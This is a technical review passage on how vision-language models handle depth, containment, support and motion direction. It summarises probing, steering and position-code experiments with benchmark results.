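The position codes give a VLM the row and column of each patch, but not an object's distance from the camera. The model has to infer depth from cues such as overlap, apparent size and height in the picture. Objects higher in the picture are usually farther away, but the height cue is misleading when the nearer object is higher up.

### When higher means farther

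*Why Far Looks Up* derives the cue for a level camera above a flat surface. A point on the surface at distance Z appears

y = fH / Z

pixels below the horizon, where H is the camera's height above the surface and f is its focal length in pixels. As Z grows, y shrinks, so the point moves up the picture towards the horizon. If an object stands on something of height h, H − h replaces H, and its place in the picture no longer depends on distance alone.

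Suppose the camera is 50 cm above a table and f is 1,000 pixels. In the first scene, the cup and the plate both stand on the table. In the second, the cup is on a 40 cm stack of boxes.

| Scene | Plate | Cup | Higher in the picture | Farther away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the table | 1 m away, 500 pixels below the horizon | 2 m away, 250 pixels below | cup | cup |
| Cup on boxes | 2 m away, 250 pixels below | 1 m away, 100 pixels below | cup | plate |

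Height in the image is a valid cue to which of two objects is farther away when both rest on the same surface below the camera. The cue reverses for lamps on a ceiling, where the farther lamp appears lower, and it is useless when the camera points straight down.

Everyday photographs mostly fit the first scene. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, used depth sensor data from indoor photographs and found that the lower of two objects was the closer one in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height. The larger object was the closer one in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. In CV-Bench's depth questions, the lower object is the closer one in 363 cases and the farther one in 65, excluding questions where the objects are at nearly the same height. A model that used only height would therefore get about 85% of these 428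 questions right.

### Accuracy when the cue misleads

*Why Far Looks Up* reports accuracy separately for questions where height in the image agrees with true depth and questions where it doesn't. EmbSpatial tests spatial relations in indoor scenes with four-option questions. SpatialTunnel consists of rendered images of a square corridor with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. Moving an object around the walls changes its height in the image but not its depth.

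| Test | Model | Cue agrees | Cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% |
| EmbSpatial | Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% |
| CV-Bench, depth | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| CV-Bench, depth | Qwen3-VL-235B | 98.1% | 90.8% |
| SpatialTunnel | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.3% | 34.2% |
| SpatialTunnel | Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| SpatialTunnel | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 67.3% | 55.2% |
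| SpatialTunnel | GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| SpatialTunnel | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.3% |

The gap in real photographs could have other causes, since objects on shelves or hanging from ceilings may be harder to judge anyway. The corridor removes most such differences, and the gap remains in all of these models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the gap is much smaller in the strongest models.

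*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) tested eight depth cues, alone and in pairs, and found that VLMs ordered objects by depth more accurately whenever height or relative size was present.

*Why Far Looks Up* also claims that the bias grows as models train on more spatial data, but its results are mixed. After two million training examples, the gap on EmbSpatial grew from 22.1 to 36.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the other two models it shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 25.8 points in Molmo-7B and from 21.9 to 19.6 in NVILA-Lite-2B.

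### How height and distance overlap in the activations

To compare the two axes inside a model, the researchers asked each question twice with the two objects' roles swapped, and subtracted the last token's activation in one run from that in the other. Averaging these differences over many EmbSpatial images gave one vector each for "above", "below", "far" and "close". They then measured the overlap between height and distance as

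¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The result is 0 if the two axes are unrelated and 1 if "above" points exactly the same way as "far" and the opposite way from "close". It was 0.457 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.539 in NVILA-Lite-2B. The vectors for left and right were nearly at right angles to both axes.

RoboRefer, a model built on NVILA-Lite-2B and trained on more than 20 million spatial examples, had an overlap of only 0.362. When height was misleading, it got 59.7% of the EmbSpatial questions right, compared with 27.1% for NVILA-Lite-2B. But low overlap alone doesn't predict resistance to the height cue. Molmo-7B had an even lower overlap, 0.279, and got only 34.9% of these questions right. Spatial training raised its overlap to 0.474 and its accuracy on these questions to 39.5%.

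A better predictor was how consistently the difference vectors for distance pointed in one direction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.043 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.182 in RoboRefer. For left and right, it was 0.367 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Consistency measured on SpatialTunnel correlated with accuracy on the misleading questions in EmbSpatial (0.76) and CV-Bench (0.80). But most of the models compared are versions of the same three, so they aren't independent cases.

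Two features of the method could produce some overlap between height and depth even in a model with a separate depth axis. In most EmbSpatial images the farther object is higher, so a vector for "far" can pick up a difference in height that the model represents correctly. The method also measures activations at the last token, where the answer forms, about 70% of the way through the network or later. If a model uses height to choose its answer, those activations will reflect that choice, whatever its image tokens contain.

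Kang and colleagues steered object words in LLaVA-1.5-7B with location vectors, which come from a flat grid and contain no depth information. Moving an object up made "above" more likely and "below" less likely, as expected, but it also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely.

The perspective cue predicts the reverse, since a higher object should seem farther away and therefore behind. Kang and colleagues also compared the activations of the relation words with the location vectors. They write that "above" overlaps with "behind" and "below" with "front", but their figure caption pairs "above" with "front" and "behind" with "below". Only the caption's pairing fits the steering result. The experiment shows that height and depth are not separate in this model, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned "higher means farther". The edits were also several times longer than the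 activations they changed.

### The encoder's row code and the depth cue

If a model uses height to judge depth, it may get the height from the vision encoder's position code. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested this by mirroring the row code while leaving the pixels unchanged, as they had done with the column code for left and right. On 314 held-out depth questions from CV-Bench, mirroring the row code changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, mirroring the column code changed 19.7%, and mirroring the height ids in the language model changed 6.1%.

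Mirroring the row code reverses the height cue, so answers that followed the cue should change and answers that went against it should mostly stay the same.

| Model | Original answer | Number of answers | Changed by mirrored rows | Changed by mirrored columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | follows the cue | 196 | 51.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | goes against it | 29 | 17.2% | 27.6% |
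| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | follows the cue | 188 | 46.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | goes against it | 37 | 10.8% | 51.4% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the 17.2% is only five of 29 answers. The 3B model shows the same split, with a smaller overall difference between the two mirrors. Mirroring the rows changed 37.3% of its answers, and mirroring the columns changed 27.1%.

Shifting or shuffling the rows had a similar but weaker effect in the 7B model, changing 24.1% of the answers that followed the cue and 10.3% of the others. Of the answers that changed, 94.0% named the higher object as the closer one, almost the same share as with the mirror (95.2%). The model therefore seems to need an intact row code to use the cue, but the experiment doesn't show that mirroring the code makes the model use the cue in reverse. The difference between the two groups of answers also did not replicate on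 EmbSpatial.

Cui, Yang and colleagues found no sign that the 7B model overuses height in the image as a cue for depth on CV-Bench. Its answers followed height on 84.9% of the questions where height favoured one object, exactly as often as the correct answers did. The model still makes mistakes because it only partly distinguishes scenes where the cue fails from scenes where it works.

### Reading depth from the image tokens

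Zou and Marttinen rendered rooms with two simple shapes and looked for depth information in the shapes' image tokens. They set depth, apparent size and height in the picture independently. In one set of 500 scenes, the closer shape was both larger and lower, so size and height were both accurate cues to depth. In another, the closer shape was higher and the sizes were about equal, so height was misleading.

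For each object they averaged the activations of its image tokens, then subtracted one average from the other:

d = c(A) − c(B)

A linear probe on d was trained to predict which object was closer, using scenes where neither size nor height predicted depth, so it couldn't succeed by using either cue alone. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the depth direction found by the probe gave the right order in 99.0% of the scenes where height was misleading, while the model answered correctly in 42.8%.

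The probe may be using cues that vary with distance, such as how foggy an object looks, rather than distance itself. The rendered rooms contain fog that thickens with distance, as well as shading and a patterned floor. Real photographs are a better test, and the researchers trained a new probe for them. When height was misleading in the photographs, the depth direction was right for 82.6% of the pairs and the model for 75.0%, a much smaller gap than in the rendered rooms.

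The signal depends on the image. The depth direction's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when a grey image replaced the photograph and tokens were taken from the same positions. It may have fallen below chance because those positions still carry the misleading height. Remembering typical arrangements of objects can't explain the result either, since accuracy was about the same (84.4%) for object combinations absent from the probe's training data.

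### Writing the depth direction back

To test whether the model can use this signal, Zou and Marttinen strengthened it. They took the sign of the readout z = v · d, where v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and added

+α m sign(z) v to the tokens of A, and −α m sign(z) v to the tokens of B

where m is the average length of an activation in that layer. The edit never uses the correct answer for the test image. If the readout is wrong, the edit pushes the model towards the wrong object. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit.

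| Model | Rendered, cues agree | Rendered, height misleads | Photographs, cues agree | Photographs, height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% → 99.6% | 42.8% → 71.4% | 89.2% → 87.9% | 75.0% → 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6% → 96.8% | 7.4% → 47.0% | 86.2% → 85.2% | 46.5% → 61.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4% → 97.8% | 24.2% → 32.2% | 87.5% → 87.5% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4% → 96.8% | 34.0% → 37.6% | 85.2% → 78.4% | 39.6% → 38.2% |

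In the rendered scenes where height was misleading, random directions left Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at 41.5%. Writing the depth direction to the last token raised accuracy only to 47.6%. Telling the model not to use the cues lowered accuracy to 36.0%. The gain therefore depends on both the direction and editing the objects' own tokens.

For Qwen3-VL-8B in the rendered scenes, α was 1, so the added vector was as long as an average activation. That is probably much larger than the natural difference between a near and a far object along v, so the gain doesn't show how much the model normally relies on this direction. The gain also didn't carry over to the depth questions in the CV-Bench benchmark, where the edit lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%.

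### A missing depth axis or an unused one

These results may mean that VLMs lack a depth axis and use height instead. The weak, inconsistent distance vectors in *Why Far Looks Up* support this reading, as does the mixing of height and depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Alternatively, the models may have depth information but often not use it, as Zou and Marttinen conclude.

Zou and Marttinen found depth in the image tokens, while the evidence for a missing depth axis comes from object words and the last token. When they probed the last token in rendered scenes, they could often decode the letter of the correct option but could hardly tell which object was closer. Depth could therefore be present in the image tokens and only partly reach the words that the model uses to compare objects. Probing the object words for depth in scenes where height is misleading would test this.

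GPT-5.2's results also support the second reading, if the model uses the same weights with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it answered most of the misleading SpatialTunnel questions correctly, so it must have had access to depth information that it often did not use when answering immediately.

How well the second reading fits depends on the model and the images. Qwen3-VL-8B's preference between the two answers varied only weakly with the depth readout in the rendered scenes, but followed it on photographs even without an edit. So this model seems to use depth, or something closely correlated with it, in photographs. On photographs where height is misleading, Gemma-4-12B's depth direction was right for 83% of the pairs, but the model was right for only 39.6%, a much larger gap. Strengthening that direction didn't help, so a weak depth signal is unlikely to be the whole problem. Gemma's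 later layers may use a different direction for depth, or they may give height more weight however strong the depth signal is.

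## Containment and support

"Left of" and "behind" depend on where two objects lie along an axis. Whether a ball is inside a box also depends on the size of both objects and on where the box's boundary is.

### Why two centres are not enough

Take a ball of radius 0.2 centred at 1 on a line, and a box centred at 0. The ball is to the right of the box's centre because 1 − 0 is positive. For "inside", the condition is

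|c(ball) − c(box)| + r ≤ w

where c is a centre, r is the ball's radius and w is half the box's width. If w is 2, the left-hand side is 1.2 and the ball is inside. If w is 0.5, the box ends at 0.5 and the ball begins at 0.8, so the ball is outside. The centres are the same in both cases.

The location vectors that Kang and colleagues found on object words describe one place per object. If a ball and a box occupy the same two places in two scenes, a model that uses only those places must give the same answer for both. To tell the scenes apart, a VLM needs the objects' extent, the boundary, or a cue such as the front of the box hiding part of the ball. Outlines alone can mislead, because the outline of a ball in front of a box can lie entirely within the box's outline.

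### Eight relations between regions

The region connection calculus gives these distinctions exact names. *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning* (2025) describes its eight-relation version, RCC-8, as exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so exactly one of the eight holds between any two regions. Rotating, scaling or stretching the whole scene does not change these relations.

In the table, region B runs from −2 to 2 on a line, and region A varies.

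| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example of A |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected (DC) | They share no point | 3 to 4 |
| Externally connected (EC) | They share only boundary points | 2 to 3 |
| Partially overlapping (PO) | Their interiors overlap, but neither contains the other | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Tangential proper part (TPP) | A is within B and touches its boundary | 1 to 2 |
| Non-tangential proper part (NTPP) | A is within B and clear of its boundary | 0 to 1 |
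| Equal (EQ) | They are the same region | −2 to 2 |
| Inverse of TPP (TPPi) | B is within A and touches its boundary | −2 to 3 |
| Inverse of NTPP (NTPPi) | B is within A and clear of its boundary | −3 to 3 |

Applying RCC-8 to a real box requires deciding which region counts as the box. A ball on the floor of a cardboard box is externally connected to the cardboard, but it is a tangential proper part of the space the cardboard encloses. A spoon in a cup partially overlaps the cup's hollow, because the handle sticks out. The everyday word "inside" therefore covers more than one RCC-8 relation.

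### Contact, support and the words "in" and "on"

Support means that one object holds another up against gravity, whereas contact only means that they touch. RCC-8 can't express support. It classifies both a cup standing on a shelf and a magnet stuck to the shelf's underside as externally connected to the shelf. Turning the shelf upside down wouldn't change that relation at first, but the cup would fall.

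The English prepositions "in" and "on" don't correspond exactly to containment and support. The top apple in a heaped bowl is "in" the bowl although it lies above the rim, and most of a light bulb "in" a socket is outside it. A cup on a table rests on it, but a picture on a wall hangs from a nail, and a ring on a finger surrounds the finger. A model could learn when people say "in" and "on" without having a general representation of either containment or support, and experimenters who take their labels from prepositions can't easily tell whether it has one.

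### "On" and "under" in upside-down photographs

Cui, Yang and colleagues also ran a vertical version of the reverse test in their position-code study, which bears on support. They flipped What'sUp photographs upside down, then flipped the height codes back in both the vision encoder and the language model. In a photograph of a cup on a table, the cup's patches were then upside down and later in the sequence, but kept their original height codes. A model that relies on the codes should still answer "on", while one that relies on the content or the order of the rows should answer "under", as it does for an upside-down photograph with unchanged codes.

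In the first count, the models' answers differed from those for the flipped photograph on 36.4 to 64.6% of the "on" and "under" questions, compared with 91.7 to 97.6% of the left–right questions in the horizontal version of the test. These figures are not directly comparable, because a real vertical flip left 28 to 50% of the "on" and "under" answers unchanged. On those questions, a model that kept its original answer counted as agreeing with the flipped photograph. The first count also included changes from "under" to "left", which don't show which object the model places on top.

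A stricter measure is how often restoring the code brought back the original answer, counting only questions the model answered correctly in both orientations.

| Model | "On" and "under" | "Left" and "right" | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.6% | 66.2% | −5.6 points (−18.0 to 6.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.4% | 81.2% | −9.8 points (−20.4 to 0.4) |
| InternVL3-2B | 66.2% | 91.3% | −25.2 points (−37.4 to −13.4) |

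Among the answers that did not return, between 18 and 37% of the "on" and "under" answers matched the flipped photograph, compared with 0 to 5% of the left–right answers. The remaining left–right answers went to "on" or "under", a sign of disruption. This contrast is clear only in InternVL3-2B, and the experimenters chose this count after seeing the main results.

Visible signs of support could explain why some vertical answers follow the content. But What'sUp asks about support only on the vertical axis, so the axis itself could also be the reason. CV-Bench helps a little to separate these explanations, since its vertical questions ask about "above" and "below". Restoring the code kept 80.2% of the vertical answers and 91.0% of the horizontal ones in InternVL3-2B, and 80.9% and 90.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These two models therefore show a gap of about 10 points even when the questions don't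 ask about support. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gap was about 3 points in the opposite direction. The order of the image tokens' rows may also contribute, because reversing it alone changed between 16.9% and 18.7% of the vertical CV-Bench answers in the two Qwen models.

The reverse experiment suggests that the models' "on" and "under" answers depend mostly on height. Mirroring only the encoder's row code, while keeping the photograph upright, changed 77.9 to 83.8% of these answers, 33.3 to 57.5 percentage points more than the most disruptive of the other row rearrangements. Adding ordering vectors also corrected many "on" and "under" errors in Qwen2-VL-2B.

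The vertical questions in What'sUp require only a judgement of height. A model that treats "on" as another word for "above" would get them all right, so a high score is no evidence that the model recognises contact or support.

### Inside and outside a closed curve

Drawings of closed curves remove the cues that come with familiar objects. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, examined networks that label every pixel of a picture as inside or outside a single curve. Two methods solve this problem for any curve:

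- Draw a straight line from the pixel to the edge of the picture and count how often it crosses the curve. The pixel is inside if the number is odd.
- Start at the edge of the picture and colour neighbouring pixels step by step, stopping at the curve. The pixels that the colour never reaches are inside.

A point between the arms of a thin closed curve shaped like a horseshoe can lie at the centre of the whole shape and still be outside the curve. A line from that point through one arm crosses the curve twice, once on each side of the arm. The centre-and-width formula for the box would wrongly put the point inside.

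Villalobos and colleagues proved that networks of practical size can carry out both methods. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer, can count crossings, and a recurrent network, which repeats the same local step, can spread the colour. But when trained in the usual way, the networks learned features of the particular curves they had seen. Several scored close to 100% on new curves of the same kind but failed on other kinds. Only recurrent networks trained on small pictures learned a method that worked for nearly any curve.

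These models were not VLMs, and most VLM encoders let distant patches exchange information directly, so they may not have the same difficulty. Still, the result shows that a model can be almost perfectly accurate on familiar shapes and fail on unfamiliar ones, which matters for any probe of "inside".

*CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gave VLMs hand-drawn pictures of several closed curves that never touch and asked for a tree showing which region lies directly within which. If region 0 is the area outside all the curves, two nested curves give the links 0–1 and 1–2, while two separate curves give 0–1 and 0–2. An answer counted only if the entire tree was correct.

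The table shows results for the easy pictures. A correct tree has the right number of regions, so subtracting the published scores divides the errors into two groups.

| Model | Tree correct | Right number of regions, wrong tree | Wrong number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.1% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.9% | 4.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 33.3% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
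| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.4% | 13.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 21.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 1.7% | 30.5% | 67.8% |

Most errors involve a wrong number of regions, so a low score only partly reflects a failure to judge containment. A model may miss a curve or merge two curves before judging how they are nested. The score also depends partly on the output token limit. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking scored 21.7% with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, but 2.8% with half that limit.

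The test used only 45 easy pictures, with four attempts at each, and newer models may do better. On the 456 harder pictures, which include mazes and dense groups of curves, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 28.7% of the trees right.

Mohseni and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the task by rewarding correct answers. Its score rose to 31.7% on the easy pictures, but by only 1.1 points on the hard ones. This result is difficult to interpret because the reward compared trees without regard to which region was the outside. Two nested curves and two separate curves then have the same tree, so the training could reward a model for confusing them.

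Scores on realistic scenes are even harder to link to containment specifically. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups containment, support, occlusion and visible layout into one category of questions about first-person videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.2% in that category and people scored 97.9%, but the model could be better or worse at any one of the four than its combined score suggests.

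### Nested boxes in a text grid

One behavioural example suggests how row and column information could interfere with containment. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) converted short stories about spatial relations into text grids, which the language model Qwen3-32B used to answer questions. The test included no images and no analysis of the model's activations.

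In one story, box two is inside box one without touching box one's edge, and an orange apple is inside box two, touching box two's edge. In RCC-8 terms, the apple is a tangential proper part of box two, which is a non-tangential proper part of box one. The apple can't touch box one's edge, so it must be a non-tangential proper part of box one too.

The grid listed each box's contents on the rows below its name, with brackets to mark the nesting. When given a grid with only the relevant objects, the model answered that the apple was "below" and "right" of box one. Rajpal and colleagues explain that the model had compared rows and columns and missed the nesting. With the full grid, it found the correct relation but added "below", which made the answer wrong.

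In a story with three boxes, by contrast, the model answered correctly from the reduced grid but gave only "below" when the full grid listed more objects. These are individual cases chosen to illustrate errors. On average, the reduced grids raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 48.8% to 70.4% on questions that asked for all the relations between two objects. A VLM might make a similar mistake with an image, since its encoder also supplies rows and columns, but testing that requires images and access to the activations.

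### What a test of containment would need

A test on a VLM could start with pairs of scenes in which the ball and the container keep the same centres and only the boundary changes. Changing the width of a box, as in the example with half-widths of 2 and 0.5, isn't enough on its own. The condition for "inside" can be rewritten as

w − |c(ball) − c(box)| − r ≥ 0

which is a weighted sum of width, distance and radius. A linear probe could compute it from activations that encode those three quantities separately, even if the VLM never combines them.

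Better pairs would also keep the container's width and height the same. In a drawing, the ball could lie inside a closed oval in one picture and outside a closed horseshoe shape, between its arms, in the other. In rendered scenes, the ball could be inside a glass box or just in front of it, with the camera and the ball's apparent size adjusted so that the outlines match. Each set should also include balls at several distances from the centre, so that no single measurement predicts the answer.

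The probe should then transfer to containers absent from its training data, for example from boxes and bowls to bags, drawers and drawn curves. Both scenes of a pair must be in the training set or both in the test set. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) took this precaution when it probed Qwen2.5-VL for a relation in 710 controlled construction images, so the probe had to work on scenes it had not seen. The probe should also outperform a predictor given only the measured centres, sizes and outlines, the kind of control that Dan used.

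To test whether the VLM uses the signal, the experimenter could swap activations between the two scenes of a pair, first at the image tokens and then at the object words. A successful swap should change the answer to "Is the ball inside the box?" without changing answers about left and right, distance or the size of the box. Questions about contact need separate controls, because a ball can touch a container from inside or outside. *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (2025) separates questions about which shapes lie inside a region from questions about whether curves intersect.

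To check that the swap doesn't just make the model more likely to say "inside", the experimenter could ask it about a consequence, such as whether the ball would move with the box if someone carried the box away.

Testing "on" requires different pairs of scenes. A cup could stand on a table in one scene and hang just above it from a thin string in the other, at almost the same height in the image. A third scene, in which the hanging cup touches the table while the string still carries its weight, would separate contact from support.

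## Motion direction and paths

A VLM needs several frames to answer questions about movement, and what it must extract from them depends on the question.

### What a short video has to supply

In a hypothetical four-frame video, a ball moves across a table from a plate to a cup, and a lamp turns on while the ball is moving.

| Frame | Ball's column | Ball's place | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | on the plate | off |
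| 2 | 5 | above a vase | off |
| 3 | 8 | above the table | on |
| 4 | 11 | in the cup | on |

The direction of motion depends on the sign of

x(later frame) − x(earlier frame)

which is 11 − 2 = +9 here, so the ball moved right. "Did the lamp come on before the ball reached the cup?" is a question about order in time. It requires the frame numbers of two events, 3 and 4, but no locations.

A path has a source, a course and a goal. To confirm that the ball went from the plate, over the vase and into the cup, a model has to relate the ball to a different object at each stage.

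If a video shows a ball moving from a plate, over a vase, to a cup, playing the frames backwards reverses the direction and the order of events, making the cup the source and the plate the goal. The ball still passes over the vase, so an experiment that only reverses frames can't test whether a model represents the course the ball takes.

### Simple movements that models get wrong

*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested motion direction with videos of a single object moving left, right, up or down. The object was either a plain shape or a cut-out photograph of a real thing, and the background was either one colour or a real scene. Start and end positions varied at random, so the object's position in a single frame revealed little about its direction. The model chose among four lettered options in random order, so it had to match the direction to a letter that varied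 between questions.

| Model | Plain shape, plain background | Cut-out, real background | Average of all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 27.6% | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 66.6% | 41.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 50.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.5% | 51.1% | 57.3% |

Guessing among the four directions gives 25%. Lee and colleagues attribute most higher scores to biases in the models' answers. But if the four directions are equally common, a model that recognises only whether the movement is horizontal or vertical scores 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 69.5% on the simplest videos, so it must have some ability to tell left from right or up from down. The test included none of the strongest systems of 2026.

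Better prompts did little to help LLaVA-Video-7B. Marking the edges of the frame, adding a coordinate grid and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy to 34.7% at best. Its training data may be part of the reason, since Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of its video training examples depend on direction.

### Direction inside the model

The same model's activations contain the direction almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes at several points on the videos of plain shapes.

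| Where the probe was applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Output of the connecting network (projector) | 96.5% |
| Image tokens in the language model, average over layers | 98.1% |
| Last token of the prompt, average over layers | 95.3% |
| The model's own answer | 27.6% |

Lee and colleagues call this a "direction binding gap", meaning that the model represents the direction but fails to connect it to the right answer option. The model also failed when it gave open-ended answers, so the random order of the options doesn't fully explain the problem.

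The probes could succeed even if the model never computes motion direction. A weighted sum over the features of all frames can subtract the object's early position from its late one, so the encoder would pass this test even if it processed each frame separately. The last token provides stronger evidence because a single vector there must combine information from several frames. However, that vector could still encode the start and end positions separately, with the probe doing the subtraction. The model would then fail because it never computes the direction, rather than because it can't match a direction to an answer option.

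### What training fixes

Lee and colleagues next trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 100,000 videos of plain shapes on plain backgrounds. They kept the vision encoder and the original language model weights fixed, and changed only the projector and small adapters added to the language model. They also tried an extra training loss, DeltaDirect. For each pair of neighbouring frames it takes

δ = average over image tokens of (token in the later frame − token in the earlier frame)

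at the output of the projector, and trains a linear layer to predict from δ which way the object moved. Averaging over the image discards each token's place in the grid. The prediction can therefore work only if the tokens' contents depend on where they lie, as the experiments on the encoder's position code would suggest.

| Test videos | Before training | After training | With DeltaDirect |
|---|---|---|---|
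| Plain shape, plain background | 27.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Cut-out, plain background | 23.4% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Plain shape, real background | 26.9% | 75.3% | 86.1% |
| Cut-out, real background | 25.8% | 61.0% | 72.5% |
| Real videos (chance 39.7%) | 43.1% | 58.6% | 64.5% |

After training, the model was nearly perfect on the kind of video it was trained on, but training helped less as the scenes became more complex. To find out why, Lee and colleagues computed a vector for each direction by averaging the last token's activations over all videos with that direction and subtracting the overall average. In late layers, the vectors for a given direction pointed almost the same way in all four kinds of video, with cosines above 0.9, but they were clearly shorter in the complex scenes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the right directions but represents them too weakly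 in those scenes.

The average vector can be short even when the signal in each video is strong. If 80% of the videos give a vector of length 10 and the other 20% give its exact opposite, the average has length 6. Some of the results suggest that this happens. For cut-outs on real backgrounds, the probe was 12.1 points more accurate than the model's answers after training, which puts it at only about 73%. Most of the fall in answer accuracy from 99.7% to 61.0% therefore appears in the probe as well, so the direction itself had become harder to read.

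Scaling the signal up to its size in the simple videos raised accuracy by up to 15.5 points. But this edit used the object's true direction in each video, so it pushed every activation towards the correct answer and could have helped even where the model's activations held no information about the direction. Zou and Marttinen avoided this problem in their depth experiments by strengthening whatever the model's own readout indicated.

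DeltaDirect is better evidence that a stronger signal helps, because the model gets no hint about the test videos. Where the loss is applied also matters. Applying it to the last token, where the gap had appeared, left average accuracy on the synthetic videos at 27.7%, compared with 85.9% when it was applied to the projector's output.

### Time markers on object words

Kang and colleagues looked for a temporal counterpart to their spatial IDs. They reversed the frames of videos from the MVBench benchmark and swapped activations between the forward and reversed runs. In LLaVA-Video, swapping the activations at the object words had its effect in the middle layers, as it had for photographs, but the results were noisier.

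They then extracted temporal IDs from synthetic eight-frame videos, using the same method as for locations but with times instead of grid positions. The activation of the word "before" was closer to the IDs for early frames, and that of "after" was closer to the IDs for late frames. For MVBench videos, adding a late ID to an object word made "after" more likely, and adding an early one made "before" more likely. These edits used the same method as the spatial ones, so the earlier doubts about very large added vectors apply here too.

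These IDs mark a time, which is not enough to encode a movement. Suppose a word's activation is the sum of the IDs for each place the ball has been and each time it was there. A ball moving right contributes left + early + right + late, and a ball moving left contributes right + early + left + late, which is the same sum. To represent direction, the model must also keep track of which location goes with which time. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model does this, and they describe their temporal questions as "appearance-based".

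### Frame order and position codes

A video model can get the order of frames from the position IDs in its language model or from the sequence itself. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) separated these two sources in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using TempCompass questions about actions, speed, direction, changes in objects and the order of events.

Reversing the time ids while leaving the frames in place lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, whereas reversing the frames while leaving the ids in place lowered it by up to 15.5 points. Some of the larger drop is expected, because a reversed video of a ball rolling right shows a ball rolling left, and a model that represents the motion correctly should assign a lower probability to the original answer.

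Blocking attention showed where the model builds up the order of the frames. Blocking frames from attending to earlier frames did the most damage around layer 10 of 28, and blocking the question's words from attending to the frames did the most around layer 15. Blocking the last token from attending to the frames had very little effect. The model merges the eight input frames into four. Letting the question attend only to the last of these four lowered the score by less than 2 points, while letting it attend only to the first lowered it by over 8 points on multiple-choice questions.

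The image tokens of the last frame seem to carry the order of what came before, rather than just more visual content. Shi and colleagues tested this by reversing the videos in yes/no questions whose answers depend on order. With the videos reversed, restricting the question to the last frame shown lowered the likelihood of the original answer most, while restricting it to the first frame shown raised it.

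Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found that the Molmo2 model family works differently. Its image tokens can attend to later frames as well as earlier ones, so the models can no longer infer frame order from the sequence alone. Rahman reversed the frames and counted how often each model named the direction shown in the reversed video and how often it named the original direction, with chance at 25%.

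| Model | Codes match reversed frames: names reversed direction | Codes keep original order: names reversed direction | Codes keep original order: names original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Changing only the position codes makes Molmo2 report the opposite movement, while Qwen3-VL mostly follows the frames. PerceptionLM, a third model family, falls between the two. Scoring both answers also shows whether a model followed the reversed video or was merely confused, which the drop measured by Shi and colleagues can't show. The three families differ in training as well as design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of their different results. Qwen3-VL-8B also got only 38% of the unreversed clips right, compared with 79% of the reversed ones, so a preference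 for certain answers probably affects its scores.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the accuracy of a linear probe for frame order rose from 27% at layer 3 to 84% at layer 20. Reversing the position codes prevented this rise but lowered the model's accuracy on questions about changes in objects only from 94.4% to 86.8%. Most of those answers therefore can't depend on the signal the probe found.

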